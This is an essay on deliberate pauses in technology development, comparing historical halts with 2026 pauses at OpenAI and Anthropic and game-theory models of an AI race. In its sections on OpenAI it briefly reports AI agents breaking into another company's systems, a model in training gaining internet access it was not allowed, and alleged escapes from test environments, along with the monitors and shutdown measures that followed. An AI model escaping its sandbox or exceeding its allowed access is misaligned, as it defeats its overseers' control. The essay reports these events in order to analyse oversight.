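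In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026), a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang think the companies and the governments are each caught in a *stag hunt*. In this game, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and settles for a hare only after losing trust that the others will cooperate. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country could gain by racing.

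In a hypothetical example, a country scores 4 if both it and its rival slow down, 3 if it races while the rival slows down, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. If the chance that the rival slows down is *p*, slowing down scores 4*p* on average, and racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds, so a country that trusts its rival enough will do it without being forced.

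Landemore and Tang argue that this trust requires inspection and a witness whom all sides believe. They doubt that evaluators can be that witness if AI companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply. An independent assembly might be more credible, but it would still depend on inspectors, because its members couldn't see for themselves whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace. Members from countries where it is dangerous to contradict the government would find it hard to be independent.

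The plan fails if leaders value winning more than Landemore and Tang assume. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from slowing down, however likely the rival is to slow down. No witness could then persuade a country to slow down, and only penalties or a change of mind would help. Some leaders seem to think whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else, while others think superintelligence would destroy the winner too. An assembly might be more useful for changing leaders' minds about this than for monitoring a deal.

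### Too technical, secret or urgent?

Critics often object that AI is too technical for citizens' panels. The journalist Alan Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, suggests that AI is developing too fast for even its builders to understand, let alone lawmakers. If he is right, expertise is a weaker reason than usual for leaving the decision to the builders. Some questions need experts, such as whether a model can break out of a secure computer system. But experts have no special authority on how much risk other people should bear or what the model is for.

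A panel could settle those questions and leave the measurements to evaluators. If it barred companies from training any model with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping human control, for example, the limit would look more exact than it was, because nobody can yet estimate that chance reliably. The panel would do better to decide who has to prove what, and what happens if they can't.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because evidence about a frontier model may include trade secrets or weaknesses that criminals could exploit. Courts deal with this by closing hearings and ordering jurors not to talk, and a panel could do the same. But the public would then have to trust a few strangers who could not fully explain their advice. Winner had also hoped that the news media would find his panels fascinating, and journalists could not attend closed hearings. The more general question of what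 people want from AI involves few secrets, so a panel could discuss it in public.

The 2008 panels took a month, so a similar panel would fit into the 60 to 90 days of Amodei's proposed waiting period if the organisers had chosen its members beforehand. It would be useless in an emergency like the one in July, when somebody needed the authority to shut the agents down at once. But a panel could help decide in advance who should have that authority, and question them afterwards about how they had used it. There would be less hurry under the draft treaty, which could last for decades and leave time for many panels.

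## When have deliberate halts been carried out, and what came of them?

Most of the halts described so far are only proposals, but biologists, the US government, Amish churches and, in 2026, two AI companies have carried them out. Nearly all of them restarted at least part of what they had stopped, usually under new rules, so the value of each halt depends largely on what people did during it.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

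By 1973 biologists could join DNA from two organisms and have bacteria copy the resulting recombinant DNA. Only a few laboratories did this, but the technique was simple enough to spread quickly. Some biologists had been uneasy since 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg put off the experiment.

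In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to refrain voluntarily from two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were judging potential risks from little data. They wanted the moratorium to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading.

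The eleven people who called for the moratorium couldn't order anyone to stop, but Berg later wrote that everyone observed it, though many scientists were resentful. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret breach could have gone unnoticed.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work should resume after a seven-month moratorium, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Their summary statement describes four levels of containment and recommends using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations.

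The signatories had said the moratorium could end once the hazards were better understood or once there were ways to contain them. The scientists at Asilomar ended it on the second condition, because they had agreed on containment methods but still knew little about the hazards. Most of the evidence about the hazards came later, from research that the moratorium would have blocked. In the late 1970s, for example, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by 1982 American patients could buy insulin made by bacteria.

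In hindsight, the moratorium may have prevented nothing worse than a few harmless experiments. That doesn't make it a mistake, since nobody could have known this in 1974 and the seven-month delay did little harm. But it gives little support to the idea that scientists will use a halt to find out whether something is safe. They used this one mainly to agree on precautions, and studied the danger afterwards with those precautions in place. If a precaution fails with a weakened bacterium, scientists have time to try another, but Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty against superintelligence, fear that people would get only one attempt with it.

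The conference organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. They discussed how to do the research safely, which Winner would have called the less important question.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, worried about a new laboratory at Harvard, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments for three months. It later extended the halt. Meanwhile a small board of residents, none of them a molecular biologist, heard scientists argue both sides. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required. The council wrote the recommendations into law a month later. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the board, describes its work in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982).

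Of these cases, this one comes closest to combining Winner's two remedies, a stop and a citizens' panel. A public body was waiting for the board's advice, whereas none was waiting for advice from the 2008 forum on human enhancement. The board also didn't obstruct science the way Representative Rohrabacher later feared such panels would. But the residents were studying a local safety problem, and few of them would have had reason to ask what the research was for.

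### Dangerous viruses, 2012–17

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes viruses more harmful or easier to catch, partly to learn which natural changes to watch for. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

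In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days to allow time for public discussion, but they did not resume for a year. They had chosen 60 days before anyone knew how long governments would need to review their rules.

The US government imposed a longer halt on 17 October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories. It would not fund new projects that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and it asked researchers with existing grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The NIH told about twenty projects to stop and later exempted about half of them. The halt did not cover research funded privately or by other countries.

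The government would resume funding gain-of-function research once it had adopted a new policy for it. An advisory board held public meetings, the National Academies organised two symposia, and the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote a long analysis of risks and benefits. In 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of this research needed extra oversight. The Department of Health and Human Services published its review procedure on 19 December 2017, and the NIH lifted the halt the same day, after 38 months.

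Gryphon's analysts mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because they had too little data on laboratory accidents to reliably estimate the overall chance of a pandemic. The halt could not supply that data, since stopping experiments prevents accidents without showing how often they would have happened.

In early 2019 *Science* reported that officials had approved, without announcing it, two bird-flu projects, one led by Kawaoka and one involving Fouchier. Critics objected that the reviewers worked in secret. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, to last until officials had written a stricter policy. So three years of deliberation had produced a procedure but no lasting agreement, though by then the Covid-19 pandemic and the dispute over whether it began in a laboratory had changed the politics.

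### The Amish and the telephone

The Amish are about 400,000 Christians in North America who live in communities apart from much of modern society. Each church district has some 20 to 40 families and its own rules on dress, work and technology, which members reaffirm twice a year. The rules allow more technology than outsiders tend to think. For example, many Amish are allowed to ride in a car but not own one, and to use batteries but not the public electricity grid.

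The Amish experience with the telephone closely resembles the kind of experiment Winner proposed. The sociologist Donald Kraybill describes it in *The Riddle of Amish Culture*, as does the communication scholar Diane Zimmerman Umble in *Holding the Line* (1996). Early in the twentieth century, some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home. Others complained that the telephones brought gossip and outside influence into the home and gave people less reason to visit one another. Around 1910 the church told members to remove them. This was one of the issues in a split in which a sizable minority left the church.

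In the 1930s several families asked for a telephone they could share, mainly to call doctors. The church gradually accepted telephones in small sheds outside, where several households could use them. This let people make calls when they needed to without having calls interrupt dinner.

The Lancaster Amish went without the telephone and then took it back on new terms, roughly as Winner proposed. They kept the device itself the same but changed where it stood and who shared it. This took about 25 years, and nobody had planned the ban as an experiment or promised to review it. They began sharing telephones because families found they needed one.

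Some Amish communities now conduct something closer to a trial, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who visited several of them, describes in *What Technology Wants* (2010). An enthusiast asks the bishop for permission to try a new device, and the bishop agrees on the condition that the enthusiast will give it up if the community decides against it. The neighbours then watch how the device affects the enthusiast's family and work. This is better designed than most pilot schemes because everyone knows from the start that the answer may be no. However, it tests adoption rather than withdrawal, and because only one person uses the device, the community learns little about what would happen if everybody had one.

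The Amish also have an advantage over a city or a company because they largely agree on what they are trying to protect. Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society, argues in *Amish Technology* (2007) that they choose technologies to strengthen their values and community, and sometimes reject one mainly to stay distinct from the world around them. They may therefore reject even a harmless device.

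The Amish consent to their rules more fully than people do in most of Winner's examples, because they join the church as adults, and most Amish children eventually join. But a member who breaks the rules may lose the company of family and friends, which makes it hard to disagree. The communities can also do without many technologies only because their neighbours have them. For example, an Amish builder may not own a van but can hire a driver who does.

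### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's first halt came after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which the company published on 18 August, gives a second reason: early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

In its main pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards good results. During the pause, OpenAI attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring of model behavior.

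The two-week pause was one of several halts. Immediately after the July attack, the company had stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored each kind of work as it became safe enough. On 18 August many uses of Astra were still on hold until more secure systems were ready, with safety research due to resume first. The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run also remained on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. The published account includes no date or precise condition for lifting any of these halts.

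OpenAI stopped without a rival's agreement, which advocates of a coordinated pause often treat as essential. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that only days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But a two-week stop is easier for a company to accept than the years-long pause that some advocates want.

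Besides the two weeks they took, the changes require more computing power. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much as running the models it monitors. If the system raises an alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

The system had a real test about a month later, on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI's safeguards should have prevented. An automated alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached staff three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. In July the company had taken days to notice its agents' attack. The two incidents differed in other ways, but the September one is fairly good evidence that the work done around the August pause improved detection and did not close every gap.

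OpenAI stopped the affected training run and then decided to stop all training and testing of its most capable models, and all tool use by them. The stop would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more attack tests on the system, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It ended on 1 October, after 11 days.

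ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers kept running, as 北京商报 notes, so customers would have noticed nothing. OpenAI did not resume the affected run and planned to replace it with a new run that included more training against such behaviour.

During the halt, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal to work towards, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

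By November, OpenAI had changed much more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Training now takes place without live internet access, and teams of the company's own models keep trying to break out so that staff can find weak points. If a frontier research model reaches the internet, its work pauses automatically. Staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. A model must also pass a safety review before employees may use it outside research, and another before release. The company has held back models that were not ready, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

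These are concrete changes that outsiders could in principle check. But most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which set the condition for lifting the halt and decided when it had met that condition. EconoTimes also reports that on the day OpenAI described the new safeguards, California's attorney general announced a lawsuit over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents had allegedly escaped from test environments. The state wants a court to order stronger safeguards.

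### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the *pretraining* of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the internal values a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He also considered the six-week delay very substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

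The delay lasts at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. That condition leaves more to the company's judgement than OpenAI's did in September, when staff had a particular gap to close.

Anthropic reassigned staff as well as postponing work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already switched to safety and security in recent months, and that the company was moving more than 100 others. Amodei also credits the delay with helping staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues in internal systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, since an unused password and a flaw that exposes the model weights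 might each count as one.

Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and Ortutay reports that its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but this rise counts against the idea that investors will always object to a short delay.

Under a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the delay was real, or whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another thought it was more than a delay, because Anthropic was taking other costly steps, such as moving many researchers to safety work. An outsider can't settle this without seeing Anthropic's original schedule.

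The AI Futures Project tried to estimate the effect of the delay by running its simulation of AI progress with the pretraining run pushed back six weeks while research and development continued. Lifland reports that dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only 2 to 3 days later in the simulation, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

In the simulation, the company makes up about 39 or 40 of the 42 days in the six-week delay. This is plausible if progress depends mainly on research. Researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the postponed run starts with better methods than it would have had in November. If large pretraining runs contribute more to progress than the simulation assumes, the delay matters more. Nobody can check the figure yet, because it compares two futures and only one will happen.

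Judging the delay by this number alone would also be unfair, because Anthropic wanted to start its next run with better security, which it could do without slowing AI at all. But six weeks without pretraining would probably give the world much less than six more weeks to prepare.

Anthropic's other measure is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Häggström estimates that if six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, and nothing advances during the waits, the rule delays that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

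However, researchers would keep working with the previous model during the waits. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, account for this using the AI Futures Project's simulation and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if it remains in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

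Making researchers wait to use each new model therefore probably slows AI more than postponing a training run, though it sounds like the smaller measure. The wait recurs with every new model, and each time researchers have to work without their best tool. It could also serve as a small withdrawal experiment if Anthropic's researchers recorded how much slower they were without the new model and what they missed.

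### Short, early, few and clear?

| Halt | Who agreed | What stopped | Prior use | Length | Lifting condition | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | 11 scientists, then their field | Two kinds of experiment | A few laboratories | 7 months | Hazards understood or contained | Most work, with graded precautions |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | City council, Harvard and MIT | Riskier DNA experiments | Two universities | 7 months | Advice from residents, then a council vote | The work, with extra safeguards |
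| Bird flu, 2012–13 | 39 scientists | Experiments on spread | A few laboratories | 1 year (60 days planned) | Time for discussion | The same work |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | US government | Federal funding | About 20 projects | 38 months | A new policy | Some projects, after review |
| Amish telephones, from about 1910 | Lancaster County churches | Telephones at home | Some families | About 25 years | None | Shared telephones outside |
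| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Inside the company | 2 weeks, longer for some work | Not precisely stated | Training, with more monitoring |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and testing of top models | Inside the company | 11 days | Gap closed, more attack tests | Training without live internet access |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | Anthropic | One pretraining run | Not yet started | At least 6 weeks | Company satisfied with safety | Training due in January |
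| Anthropic's wait | Anthropic | New models in capabilities research | Inside the company | 14 days per model | Time runs out | Too early to tell |

Judging by this list, deliberate halts seem to work when they are short and early, involve few parties and have a clear end, though the table supports some of these conditions better than others.

"Early" is the description that best fits the halts in the table. Apart from the Amish, everyone listed stopped research or an unreleased product, so no customer lost anything. But people have also halted technologies in daily use, as with the highway closures and Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT. On a much larger scale, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer and were then used in refrigerators and spray cans worldwide. That halt was late, permanent and eventually almost universal,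 so it differs from the pattern in most respects.

The gain-of-function halt lasted more than three years, and the flu researchers' planned 60-day halt lasted a year. The AI halts have been much shorter, but they are a small sample of two companies over a few months, and each company was stopping its own work in a competitive market. People who propose a six-month pause can't assume from these cases that it would end on time.

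Whether these halts involved few parties depends on whether one counts those who started them or those who had to go along with them. Eleven scientists signed the 1974 letter, but the halt needed the cooperation of every laboratory that could do the experiments. The US government could end its own funding without asking anyone, but it had no power over foreign laboratories with foreign money. The AI companies did act alone, and their rivals remained free to continue.

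A clear end seems to help, but the cases do not show that a halt needs one. The September stop at OpenAI had a fairly precise condition for ending and lasted 11 days. The flu researchers set a date but did not keep to it, and the Amish had neither a date nor a condition. A clear condition may be most useful to outsiders, who can then object if a halt ends too soon. A halt with no agreed end can also collapse. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated, but without a binding treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

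In most of these cases, the people who stopped also judged when to start again, and they spent the time on safeguards or rules. Cambridge is the main exception, since the universities had to wait for the city. Only the Amish used a halt to decide what place a technology should have in their lives, and only they did not simply resume.

### How people find such cases

Researchers have searched more widely for examples of restraint in two surveys. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, collects what it calls resisted technological temptations, which are technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but largely held back from. An earlier list by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), includes nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and gene drives, a technique for spreading a gene through a wild population. Matthijs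 Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint is more common in history than people tend to assume.

Many of these cases look different from the ones in the table. Bans on cloning people have no end date and cover many countries. Public opposition, regulation and cost stalled nuclear energy in some countries without anyone declaring a halt. If these cases count, restraint is often long and involves many parties, and the tidy pattern describes only announced halts.

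The lists can't show how often attempts at restraint succeed, because their compilers looked for successes. They may include too many cases, since a project abandoned because it was too expensive can later look like a moral choice. They may also miss some, because a technology that nobody built leaves few records. Nobody knows which error is larger. The table can't show how often restraint succeeds either, because it consists mostly of well-known halts that people carried out.

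A fairer test would start with serious calls for a halt and then check which ones anyone heeded. The list would include the 2023 open letter on AI, which met most of the supposed requirements but which no leading company heeded. It would also include a 2019 appeal in *Nature* by Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, including Paul Berg. They asked countries to rule out using gene editing to make genetically modified children for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Many countries already prohibited it, but governments did not adopt the proposed worldwide moratorium, even though Berg had also helped write the 1974 letter.

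## Why have such remedies seldom been adopted?

Nobody knows how often people have seriously considered halting a technology, so the proportion of cases in which they did halt it is also unknown. Nuclear weapons are one of the few cases with a rough count. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas estimates that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Nine states have such weapons today, so roughly three quarters of the programmes left no lasting arsenal. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and the physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

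Maas keeps a list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need checking. There may be others that nobody recorded. Winner had met scientists who claimed to have stopped research because they feared its military uses, and in 1977 he wondered whether there was "an anonymous history of technical paths" that people had prudently avoided.

Much of this restraint had little to do with prudence, though. States dropped projects because they cost too much or because ministries were fighting each other, and Maas finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion behind only a few cases. Temporary disconnection may also be more common than it looks. Observant Jews stop driving and using their phones every Sabbath, for example, but for religious reasons and without recording the effects. So halts meant to teach something or prevent a disaster are probably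 uncommon, though less so than the famous arms races suggest.

### Who pays and who learns

One explanation is that the costs of a halt are immediate and fall on identifiable people, while everyone shares the knowledge it produces. Suppose that a trial without AI costs a software company $300,000 in lost work, and that the findings are worth $50,000 to each of 200 similar companies. The industry would gain $10 million, but the company running the trial would get back only $50,000, so each company waits for another to do it. The people who would lose from the trial also know that they would, and can organise against it, whereas most of those who would benefit have never heard of it.

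This explanation fits withdrawal experiments well, since most recent ones took place because researchers could pay the participants. It also fits the American halt to gain-of-function research, in which about half of the twenty or so affected projects obtained exemptions. The biologists of 1974 are a harder case because they asked for a moratorium on their own work. But they also stood to benefit, since an accident could have harmed them and their field. OpenAI likewise needed to fix its own systems. Halts seem to be possible when those who bear the burden also benefit, or when somebody else compensates them.

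The main benefit of an AI pause would be safety, which people share even more widely than knowledge. A country that paused would bear all the disadvantages itself, but its rivals' citizens would also be safer.

### When rivals keep going

Rivals may also overtake whoever stops. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, a country that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure. But the model leaves out the danger that a country loses control of its own AI.

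Gan includes that danger in a game between two countries that each choose to pause or race. The values are invented. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth 4. The countries split control equally if they make the same choice, while a country that races alone gets all of it. A catastrophe would wipe out both values. Its probability is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

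If both countries pause, each scores 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that races while the other pauses scores 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The table shows one country's score in each case.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Race | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if they both paused. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and in this version a pause is not stable.

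If Gan's other numbers stay the same, racing alone scores less than the 2.5 for a mutual pause once it carries more than a 34 percent chance of catastrophe. At 40 percent, racing alone scores 2.2, so a country has no reason to break a mutual pause, even if nobody would ever find out. But it also has no reason to be the only one to stop racing, since pausing alone scores 0.4 and both countries racing scores 1.0. It should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so, as in Landemore and Tang's stag hunt.

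Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) call it a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, but reach a compatible result. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once countries believe the technology's harms outweigh the advantage of having it first.

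How bad would a catastrophe have to be? Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 percent chance of losing control and that pausing carries none. A country has no reason to break a mutual pause if

C ≥ W / (1 − s) · (1 − e^(−B)) · P − 1

C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing, and s, the chance that racing stays safe, is 0.85. B measures how much racing improves a country's chance of winning, and P is the rival's chance of winning if both do the same. For two equally matched countries with B at 1.5, a mutual pause is stable if C is above 1 / 0.15 × 0.78 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. By a second formula, a country should pause even if its rival races if C is above about 8.9. Between these values, a mutual pause and a mutual race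 are both stable.

A lead makes agreement harder. If one country would win 73 percent of the time, its threshold falls to about 0.4, but the other country's rises to about 2.8. So the country behind has to fear a catastrophe much more before it will give up the chance to overtake.

Most people would probably consider human extinction more than nine times as bad as winning the race is good. On these assumptions, a government that believed in a 15 percent chance of extinction should stop even if its rival did not. Governments that keep racing presumably think the risk is much lower, or care about winning more than the model allows. Roussel and colleagues see signs that governments are becoming more worried, but the actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024. Two co-authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

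Verification can make a pause stable even in Gan's original game. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching a cheating country early enough for the other to resume. If they catch it, both countries race and the cheater scores 1.0. If they miss it, the cheater scores 3.2. Cheating therefore scores an average of 3.2 − 2.2q, which is less than the 2.5 from keeping to the pause if q is above about 32 percent. The threat to resume is believable because the other country would score 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

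Inspections can also reduce the gains from successful cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable if the first country to break it cannot build a large lead. In Gan's game, if inspections cut the reward for cheating from 3.2 to 2.8, catching one cheat in six would be enough to deter cheating.

But inspections cost money. In Gan's example, catching 32 percent of cheats within a year costs each country about 0.9, so a mutual pause is still worth about 1.6, more than the 1.0 from racing. About two cheats in three would still succeed, however, which would alarm a leader who thought losing the race meant losing everything. Catching 90 percent would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Cheaper inspections would therefore help a great deal. Perrigo (2026), in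 *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers working on the technology.

Rivalry explains the lack of long AI pauses better than the lack of short ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work while their competitors continued. Gan's model suggests that a leader can pause briefly and stay ahead, because a follower learns largely by copying and has less left to copy as it catches up. In the model, copying initially accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress, and a country six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that stops. Nobody has measured this share, so Gan infers it from assumptions about the lag and the catch-up time.

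The nuclear testing halt of 1958 to 1961 fits the explanation based on rivalry, since it ended when the Soviet Union resumed tests. The recombinant DNA moratorium fits less well. Competing laboratories complied for seven months without inspections, though they had far less to gain by cheating than a nuclear power would. Rivalry explains little about why Winner's remedy has seldom been adopted, because a family that gives up television for a month has no rival who would benefit.

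### Dependence, authority and inevitability

Technologies are harder to stop once people depend on them, which is why Winner thought people had little freedom to change systems they could not live without. The record mostly supports this. Organised halts usually came before many people used the technology, as Collingridge's dilemma implies. The Montreal Protocol shows that dependence does not always prevent a halt, although the development of substitutes for CFCs helped. Dependence is a strong explanation for why unplugging is rare, but a weaker one for why AI pauses are, since most proposed pauses would leave existing models running.

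Another explanation is that no institution has both the authority and the wish to stop. Most past halts covered only work that their supporters controlled. Cambridge's city council stopped experiments in Cambridge, the US government stopped its own funding, and OpenAI stopped its own training. The biologists of 1974 had no such control and relied on persuasion, which was easier because only a few laboratories could do the work.

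Nobody has authority over AI worldwide, and those with some authority have mostly been unwilling to use it. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reported in September that President Trump had indicated no interest in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also face antitrust problems. Since September, a White House accord has backed steps similar to Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside companies, but evaluators would check on development, not stop it.

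In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also thinks governments are too slow, and compares them to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Companies can act faster, but they make money by continuing to develop AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown.

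Many voters want AI development slowed, but they have little authority to slow it. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. However, someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still not want to stop it. Congress also closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which might have helped turn such worries into policy.

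Officials more often have the authority to unplug a technology than the desire to do so. A mayor can close a road for a month, but drivers will blame the mayor for the delays, and few will give credit for what the town learns.

People who believe a technology is inevitable see little reason to try stopping it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say this belief has real consequences even if technology does not drive history. In the stag hunt, a country that is certain its rival will race should race too, so the belief can be self-fulfilling. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". Many people thought some of the abandoned technologies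 in Maas's cases were inevitable at the time, which is evidence against this fatalism. The belief may discourage both remedies, but it's hard to tell how much it adds to people's ordinary fear of falling behind.

### Vague remedies

Winner partly conceded another explanation when he wrote, at the end of *Autonomous Technology*, that many of his notions would be "counted impractical". He said this was the point, because people had paid so little attention to the practical side of life that any effort to reclaim it had to seem impractical or even absurd at first. He described his suggestions less as a call to action than as an attempt to address logical problems his inquiry had raised.

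This is a weak defence, because a bad plan would seem impractical too. It also doesn't address the complaint that his proposal is vague about details such as length and consent. But researchers have since settled these details for their own trials, usually by setting dates and choosing measurements in advance. If many cities had wanted to try the idea, they could have done the same.

Some AI proposals are also vague. Leicht and Singer note that the industry has not agreed whether pacing should limit what models can do, how much computing companies use, or how they divide resources between current models and new ones. This makes an agreement hard to check. But Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets exact limits on training and chips, and no government has adopted it. OpenAI halted work in August without publishing a precise condition for resuming. A detailed plan is therefore not always necessary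 for a halt, nor is it sufficient.

### Poor bargains

Opponents of such halts offer the simpler explanation that people have good reasons to keep using their technologies, and that most halts would do more harm than good. A town that cut off its telephones for a month would lose business and put people in danger, and would learn little except that telephones are useful. Opponents add that when people don't know whether a technology is worth having, a survey or a small trial is cheaper.

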